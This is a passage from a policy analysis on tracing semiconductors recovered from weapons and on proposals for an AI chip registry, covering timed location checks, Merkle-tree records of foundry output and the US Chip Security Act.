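Foundries also have to send BIS a quarterly report on their authorised designers. It lists product names, model numbers (if known) and quantities, and includes a form for vetting the customer. The form includes questions about whether a freight company appears as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. These reports give the government production figures directly from the foundry, which a registry would need for its complete list of chips. But they don't identify individual chips,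 and they leave out designers that BIS has already approved. The original list of 33 approved designers includes NVIDIA, AMD and Google's parent company, so the reports miss most of the accelerators that a registry would cover.

Since 13 April 2026 the authorised category has been a temporary status that ends 180 days after a designer applies for full approval. How strictly BIS enforced the rule in its first year and a half is unclear. In August 2026 a member of the House of Representatives was still calling for its enforcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Three months later, Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that TSMC had paused these shipments because foundries could no longer rely on a customer's own account of a chip's performance. Morales warns that this threatens supplies of chips for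 phones, televisions and cars, since 16- and 14-nanometre processes are a decade old and many ordinary products use them. A foundry can easily check which process a chip uses, but this is a poor guide to whether the chip is for AI.

### Reading the parts in a missile

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that investigates how weapons and their parts reach war zones, has worked with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. Its investigators take apart Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons that Ukraine has recovered. Spleeters (2024), CAR's deputy director of operations, described its method to a US Senate subcommittee:

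1. The investigators photograph each component and record its markings, which usually include a lot, batch or serial number.
2. They send the manufacturer a trace request, which asks when it made the part and to whom it sold it.
3. They compare the replies from different manufacturers and look for buyers that appear in several of them.
4. They check trade data to see whether those buyers are still acquiring chips, and through which companies.

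Date codes are useful even if the manufacturer never replies. In a North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024, half of the components had readable date codes, and more than three quarters of those codes were from 2021 to 2023 (Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components*). So North Korea must have built the missile recently, with parts it bought despite long-standing United Nations sanctions. In another case, a Chinese company made a power converter between 9 and 15 January 2023, and investigators found it in a Shahed drone in Ukraine on 22 April. Within about 14 weeks, the part had been sold, built into the drone and used in an attack.

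Date codes can also show how a weapons maker adapts. Hayes (2025), in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, presents CAR's data on a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile from 2024. Russian companies made 29% of its components with 2021 date codes, but 90% of those with 2023 date codes.

The markings on a part sometimes name a company that never sold it. CAR asked manufacturers about some of the branded parts and learned that they were counterfeit.

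### How far the traces went

Spleeters reported that by February 2024, CAR had documented more than 10,000 semiconductors from over 220 weapons. It had sent more than 1,000 trace requests and received more than 350 replies. According to Hayes, the totals had grown to well over 12,000 components and 1,500 requests by April 2025.

CAR doesn't appear to publish the number of traces it has completed, and the number of replies is a poor substitute. Manufacturers often replied that the part had not been subject to export controls when they sold it, which may be true but doesn't identify the buyer. Spleeters said manufacturers could see little of their supply chains beyond one or two layers of distribution. A European manufacturer gave CAR some of the reasons: it sold through many distributors, mass-produced its parts without serial numbers, and couldn't follow resales, including those online.

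One of CAR's most detailed traces concerns two components from North Korean missiles, both from the same European company:

| Step | What CAR could establish |
|---|---|
| Manufacture | One component dates from November 2017, the other from March 2021 |
| First sale | The company legally exported them, in several consignments, to a distributor in Hong Kong |
| Next buyers | Records list three Chinese wholesalers as customers |
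| Later buyers | Unknown |
| Final use | A North Korean factory built them into missiles |

Most traces don't get this far, but this one also lacks the most important step, the transfer to North Korea. CAR found circumstantial evidence about that step. One wholesaler had taken part in trade shows between China and North Korea since at least 2009, and another was a listed customer for components from missiles that investigators examined six months apart. This evidence makes the wholesalers good leads, but it doesn't prove which of them supplied North Korea.

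An Austrian motion sensor had a shorter trail. The Kyiv Independent investigated how the sensor ended up in a Russian drone after it was sold to a company in Hong Kong. Euronews (2026) reports that the manufacturer, ams-OSRAM, dated the shipment to July 2024 and knew that the sensor had gone on to a firm in China, which it regarded as the end user.

Hayes reports that many traces, covering hundreds of supply chains, led to the same few large distributors. Authorities can act on that pattern without knowing the full history of any one chip. Spleeters told the Senate subcommittee that CAR had confidentially identified more than 200 companies of interest that were not yet sanctioned, half of them outside Russia. He rejected the claim that these chips are too common to trace, and the results support him, at least for finding suspicious distributors.

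### What the Senate found in manufacturers' records

*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines why so many requests went unanswered. It covers four US chip makers whose products often turn up in Russian weapons.

| Company | Trace requests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | At least 23 | Answered in three to four months, with manufacture dates and, if available, the shipping date, distributor and intended user |
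| Intel | Total unclear, 31 answered | Took between 1 and 14 months, and more than two thirds of the answers took at least 6 |
| Texas Instruments | More than 100 | Had apparently given CAR no findings by July 2024 |
| Analog Devices | 20 | Had not engaged with CAR by March 2024 |

AMD's answers show that a manufacturer can have useful records and find them within months. Other manufacturers gave less information. When CAR asked about distributors in one case, Intel referred it to the public list on Intel's website. Texas Instruments began researching the requests only after the subcommittee scheduled a hearing with a witness from CAR. Analog Devices told the subcommittee that it contacted CAR in July 2024, after learning that the US government trusted the organisation.

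Some information had never been collected. Texas Instruments did not appear to ask customers on its website to name the end user. When BIS asked who had ended up with the chips one suspicious customer ordered, the company could supply only the standard certifications, in which buyers tick a box to confirm that the chips are not for military use.

Oversight of distributors was a bigger gap, because most of the diverted chips seem to have passed through them. None of the four companies audited all its distributors' export controls every year, and Intel and Texas Instruments had no routine audits of those controls. In July 2023 an informant told Texas Instruments that a customer of its largest distributor might be diverting chips to Russia, and sent photographs of the boxes. Texas Instruments and the distributor both blocked the customer, but Texas Instruments didn't audit the distributor.

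The companies could often find suspicious buyers once they looked. In early 2024 BIS gave all four some customs data to compare with their sales records, and each found risky buyers. AMD then ran a special report in a commercial risk-analysis program and found 11 more. The subcommittee notes that similar customs data had been available for months. The delay was therefore partly due to incentives, which better chip IDs wouldn't change.

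### What a unique ID would have added

A lot code can be enough to identify the buyer if the whole lot went to one company. In 2023 CAR found a Japanese component in a Shahed drone and, with the manufacturer's help, linked it to a part that United Nations investigators had seen in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. Both came from a batch that the manufacturer had sent to one company in Hong Kong in 2017, so a separate number for each component would have added little.

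Manufacturers usually divide a lot of chips among several buyers. Suppose a manufacturer splits one lot among four distributors, and each distributor sells to 50 customers. The lot code on a recovered chip narrows the search to 200 customers. If every chip has its own ID and the manufacturer recorded which IDs it sent to each distributor, the search narrows to 50. If the distributor also recorded which IDs it sold to each customer, it narrows to one. But if that customer resold the chip without recording its ID, investigators can't use the records to trace it any further, however good the ID is.

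In the North Korean case, a unique ID might have shown which of the three wholesalers received each component, if the distributor in Hong Kong had recorded the IDs. It would not have shown how the component got from China to the missile factory. In the Huawei case, an ID would have added even less information about the buyer, because the design alone was enough to identify Sophgo.

Ukraine is now trying to use individual serial numbers where it can. In July 2026 its sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said it had given partner governments hundreds of serial numbers from recovered parts to investigate (President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026)). A government finds it harder to dismiss a numbered part than a general complaint about a type of component. Vlasiuk credited this kind of cooperation with removing one Dutch company's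 components from Shahed drones, though Russia may also have found a cheaper substitute. Parts made in 2025 were still arriving from the United States, Germany, Japan and elsewhere.

AI accelerators should be easier to trace than most of these parts, because they have serial numbers and are expensive enough to be worth scanning at every sale. An investigator who finds one in Shenzhen can give NVIDIA the number and should quickly learn who bought it first. But smuggled accelerators are harder to recover than the components of a missile that lands in Kyiv, because they normally stay in data centres that investigators can't enter.

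Spleeters recommended that manufacturers require point-of-sale data from their distributors, which shows who bought each product. He also suggested that companies consider waiving confidentiality clauses when there is evidence of diversion. AMD planned to go further and check whether its distributors were really selling to the customers they named. These measures would extend the manufacturer's records by one sale. That information already existed for the two components in the North Korean missiles, and it ended with three wholesalers in China. Any later sale would have been between companies that had no contract with the manufacturer and had good reasons not to report the sale to it.

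## Proposals to build an AI chip registry on existing records

Most attempts to trace missile parts ended at a company that had no duty to record where its chips went next. To address this gap, one proposal for an AI chip registry would require owners to report every sale, another would add remote location checks, and a third would protect the foundry's own records against tampering. The proposal closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, would let the US Commerce Department choose among several methods.

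### Registration with transfer reports

In 2024, Convergence Analysis studied a US rule under which companies that sell high-end AI chips would register each chip at manufacture, and owners would report later transfers to BIS, the US export control bureau.

The first part could reuse vendors' existing production records and serial numbers. Convergence Analysis estimated that NVIDIA and AMD had over 95% of the market, so BIS would need the cooperation of only two or three American companies. Most other designers rented out access to their chips instead of selling them. Such chips are less likely to be smuggled, but a registry meant to count all computing hardware would have to include them too.

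The transfer reports would be new, although the United States already makes American organisations report transfers of some military goods. Convergence Analysis suggested covering sales between foreign companies as well by expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. A Malaysian reseller that failed to report a sale could then lose access to American suppliers. This would worry a company that plans to buy more accelerators, but not a shell company set up for a single shipment. Convergence Analysis also expected strong objections from US allies.

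Funding was another problem. The president could order BIS to start a registry, but Congress would normally have to fund it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the bureau has so few resources that stopping smuggling has been almost impossible.

### A central registry with location checks

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggests combining a central registry with a remote check of each chip's location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server can't be more than

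d = c × t / 2

where t is the time until the reply arrives and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. The formula divides by two because the signal has to travel both ways. Each millisecond therefore adds 150 km to the possible distance.

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the registry lists an accelerator just across the border in Malaysia. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the accelerator is at most 600 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. This prevents an empty shell in Malaysia from passing the check by forwarding the random number to a real accelerator in China.

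A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so IAPS considers the method harder to fake than GPS. It is much less precise, but an export control officer usually only needs to know which country a chip is in.

Slow replies are harder to interpret because a busy network can delay them. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds shows only that the accelerator is within 3,000 km of Singapore, an area that includes both the Malaysian data centre and Shenzhen. Without landmark servers fairly close to most large data centres, the system would produce many inconclusive results.

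IAPS judges that a software-only version is feasible in the near future and relatively cheap. It could reuse the attestation keys in NVIDIA's H100 and later accelerators. The registry would supply each chip's recorded location, to compare with its reply, and a list of the chips that should be replying. Without that list, BIS might never notice a chip that didn't reply. But the check wouldn't reveal a sale between two firms in the same Malaysian city, so owners would still have to report transfers.

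### A fingerprint of TSMC's records

Cankaya wants to protect the list of chips that TSMC has made, because an employee working with smugglers might alter or delete production records. In August 2025 the Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing manufacturing secrets, and investigators found more than 1,000 photographs of TSMC's screens. The case shows that TSMC has to worry about insiders, although someone who can photograph a record can't necessarily edit it.

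Cankaya's solution is a Merkle tree, which condenses a long list into one short fingerprint. Suppose the list contains four chip IDs: A, B, C and D. TSMC applies a hash function H, such as SHA-256, to each ID. It then joins the results in pairs and hashes them again:

- a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)
- p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d)
- R = H(p, q)

The last value, R, is the root of the tree. TSMC publishes only R, which is 64 characters long in the usual notation. It keeps the four IDs and the other six hashes private. Anyone can save a copy of R, so TSMC can't quietly replace it later.

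Two years later, the police seize an accelerator and read the ID C from its die. They ask TSMC to prove that C was in its records, and TSMC gives them d and p. The police then do the following:

1. They calculate c from the ID they read.
2. They combine c with d to get q.
3. They combine p with q to get R.
4. They compare their R with the published one.

If the two match, C was in the list when TSMC published the root. The proof stays short even for long lists because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes. For a million IDs, TSMC would hand over only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

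Suppose an employee replaces C with a different ID, X, to hide the accelerator's origin. X has a different hash, which changes q and therefore the root, R. An auditor who recalculates the root from the altered database gets a value that doesn't match the published one. Deleting C would also change the root. To replace C without changing the root, the employee would have to find another ID with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

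The mismatch shows that somebody changed the list, but not where. If the auditor has an old copy of the other hashes, they can check p and q against it to find which half changed, then c and d to find the entry. TSMC would still need a backup to restore the original ID.

As Cankaya says, publishing the root reveals no sensitive information, but the proofs could leak a little. In the example, the police receive d, the hash of another chip's ID (D), and could work out D by trying every possible ID. Adding a random number to each ID before hashing it would prevent this, as it does for hashed IDs on a blockchain.

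The technique is well tested. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has used Merkle trees since 2013 and has recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates. The technique would cost TSMC almost nothing, and a root published today would be more convincing than one published after a dispute began.

The root doesn't prove that the list was complete. If TSMC had made a fifth die and left it out, the four-ID tree would still pass every check. Cankaya replies that someone would have had to plan secret production before governments had much reason to want it, and hide it from whistleblowers. That argument is fair for chips made in the past, but it becomes weaker once a registry exists and people have a reason to evade it. It also doesn't cover overproduction for profit, which doesn't need a government's involvement.

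The root also doesn't show how many chips are in the list, because Cankaya would let TSMC keep the size of each batch secret. A registry would need that number. The root doesn't show where a chip went after it left TSMC either, so in the Huawei case, even a perfectly protected record would have led investigators only as far as Sophgo.

Cankaya hopes both the United States and China could trust such a record because neither controls TSMC. China may disagree, since TSMC follows US export rules.

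### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* names Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga as sponsors of the Chip Security Act, which they introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it.

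The latest public text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed addition to the House defence bill dated 28 June. It covers AI chips for data centres, and computers containing them, that are subject to export controls. It sets these deadlines, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

| Deadline | What the Commerce Secretary has to do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on possible security mechanisms and their costs |
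| 270 days | Propose regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a security mechanism for covered chips |
| 2 years | Report on stronger mechanisms, which the Secretary may make compulsory within two more years |

The one-year requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The mechanism has to allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination, but it doesn't have to be part of the chip. The Secretary can accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, timed location checks like those IAPS proposes, or other methods that give enough confidence.

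The Secretary can also accept a company's periodic statements that all its chips are accounted for, if the company is headquartered in the US or the Secretary considers it reliable. The bill calls these statements attestations, but they rely on the company's word rather than a signed reply from the chip. A US-headquartered company has to show that it keeps secure control of the chips throughout their operation, repair and disposal.

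The bill's enforcement section comes closest to creating a registry. It allows but does not require the Secretary to keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current end user of each. To maintain the record, the Secretary may demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or exporting the chips. This power would give the government access to many of the records that companies now hold separately.

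Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help with current enforcement and future treaties. Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that the bill asks for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. In the Supermicro-linked case, the defendants allegedly used advance notice to prepare dummy servers.

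The bill has become weaker over time. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) changed the first deadline for security mechanisms from 180 days to one year. In the committee's March 2026 version, the final rule still "includes" a duty to report chips whose location can't be confirmed. By June the wording had changed to "may include".

### Its place in the fiscal 2027 defence act

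Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In August 2026 Semafor reported that the White House opposed the Chip Security Act and two related bills. House and Senate leaders nevertheless agreed to include all three in the defence act.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the chip measures the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that this was the first time Scott had signalled support for them.

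As of 4 December, congressional leaders hadn't released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Faisal reports that the Chip Security Act would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". The wording could matter a great deal, because inventory monitoring is one of the methods CSET rejected.

### CSET's assessment of tracking methods

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an assessment of ways to find out where an exported chip is. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner. The researchers looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and considered five categories:

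- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and timed location checks

Only physical inspections and timed location checks met all four criteria. All the other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

Of the approaches that fail, inventory tools are the closest to what data centres already use. Their weakness is probably that they run on the owner's computers. An owner who can make a fake version of nvidia-smi could also make an inventory tool report accelerators that are no longer there. Such a tool is useful to an owner who wants to find lost equipment, but a smuggler would want to hide that the equipment is gone. Signed replies from the chips would make the reports harder to fake, but unless the replies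 were also timed, they could still come from chips in another country.

The CSET team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods that qualified. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed location checks in any of them. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results. Feldgoise acknowledges that the timed checks have serious limitations. The team recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

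Feldgoise doesn't expect any method to end smuggling. Location checks would give BIS leads to investigate and force smugglers to spend money evading the checks. Some smugglers would give up, but nobody can know how many.

### Industry's objections and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA, a member of the association, seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview that Representative Bill Foster gave to MIT Technology Review in November. Foster said that when he discussed the technical details with NVIDIA's representatives, they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this."

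Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has nothing in writing to support his account, and NVIDIA didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm what he said. But the company's products fit his account. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) says that in December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware) outside the United States to adopt the software, which can track processors for US government audits.

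This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible. It doesn't show that the tracking would be secure, though, and Fleet Intelligence sounds more like an inventory tool than a timed location check.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location alone reveals little. An accelerator in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Real-time tracking is less important for a registry, which could check each chip once a month. The point about location is correct, and it is a good reason for a registry to also record who holds and uses each chip.

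The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees and $12 million from 2026 to 2031. CBO expects that companies would already have most of the information the government might request. This supports building on existing records, but the estimate doesn't include a registry among the ten employees' tasks. It also excludes the cost of security mechanisms to companies that need an export licence, because the law on such estimates doesn't treat licence conditions as mandates.

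Older ways of tracking chips are also expensive. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes companies sending employees to watch a production run and accompany the crates to their destination, a practice it says is open to abuse. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar's report for IAPS, describes cheaper methods that could be ready in about a year, which is also the bill's deadline for a final rule.

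The bill does little to settle companies' worries about trade secrets. It directs the Secretary to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when developing stronger mechanisms, but it doesn't specify who could search the optional record. Cankaya's proposal is easier for companies to accept because almost everything stays private, which also makes it less useful for a registry.

Customers might trust American chips less if the chips report their location. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location features could add new weaknesses to systems that use the chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in US technology, and whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions.

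The bill doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, hardware changes for location checks, or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. This should reassure some customers, although it doesn't amount to a ban on kill switches. Customers could also benefit from the bill, because the Secretary can recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

NVIDIA no longer disputes the need to act on smuggling. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, quotes an earlier claim by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was "no evidence" of diversion. Faisal reports that at a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that computers with NVIDIA chips are being smuggled into China.

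### What each proposal would have to add

All four proposals reuse something that already exists, but none could run a registry on that alone.

| Proposal | Existing records or features it could use | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence Analysis | Vendors' production records and serial numbers | Transfer reports from later owners, and a law that reaches foreign resellers |
| IAPS | Attestation keys in recent accelerators | The registry itself, landmark servers and reports of new owners |
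| Cankaya | TSMC's records of die IDs | IDs that inspectors can read, links from dies to finished products, and every record after the foundry |
| Chip Security Act | Companies' sales records and inventories | A decision to keep the optional record, and rules for updating it after each sale |

Inspectors would need to be able to read chip IDs in the field. Cankaya's proposal depends on this most, because a proof that a chip's ID is in TSMC's list is useless if nobody outside the company can read that ID from the chip. The Chip Security Act doesn't require chips to have readable electronic IDs. Its powers to request information might allow the Secretary to ask for the public keys used in attestation, but inspectors couldn't use them to identify a broken accelerator.

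The law would have to require resellers to report each sale. The Chip Security Act goes further than the other proposals because it covers transfers within foreign countries and treats violations as breaches of US export law. Large distributors would take this seriously, but small brokers with no American business might not, and BIS would have to find them before it could enforce the law.

Chips already sold are harder to register. Under the June text, the Secretary may verify the location of a chip that someone "has" exported, which could include earlier sales. But the duty to supply information for the record applies to chips "being exported", so it may not cover an accelerator that has been in a Malaysian data centre since 2024. NVIDIA's sales records could provide a first list of such chips, and honest owners could confirm that they still have them, but the owners of the hundreds of thousands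 of chips smuggled to China would have no reason to reply.

The bill also exempts chips in the United States. An American buyer therefore wouldn't need a security mechanism, and a smuggler who bought from that buyer could export the chips without installing one. The relabelled baseboards in the Houston case, for example, were in New Jersey.

None of the four proposals would give a complete list of Chinese-made chips. TSMC's records may include the dies it made for Sophgo, but not those from a Chinese foundry such as SMIC. The Chip Security Act treats foreign chips only as competition, and lets the Secretary waive its requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage. Leaving out Chinese chips is reasonable for export controls, which aim to keep American technology out of China. But under an international agreement to limit AI hardware, a country could account for every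 NVIDIA accelerator it owned and still fill an undeclared data centre with Huawei's. To prevent that, China would have to require its foundries and chip designers to keep similar records and let foreign inspectors check them.
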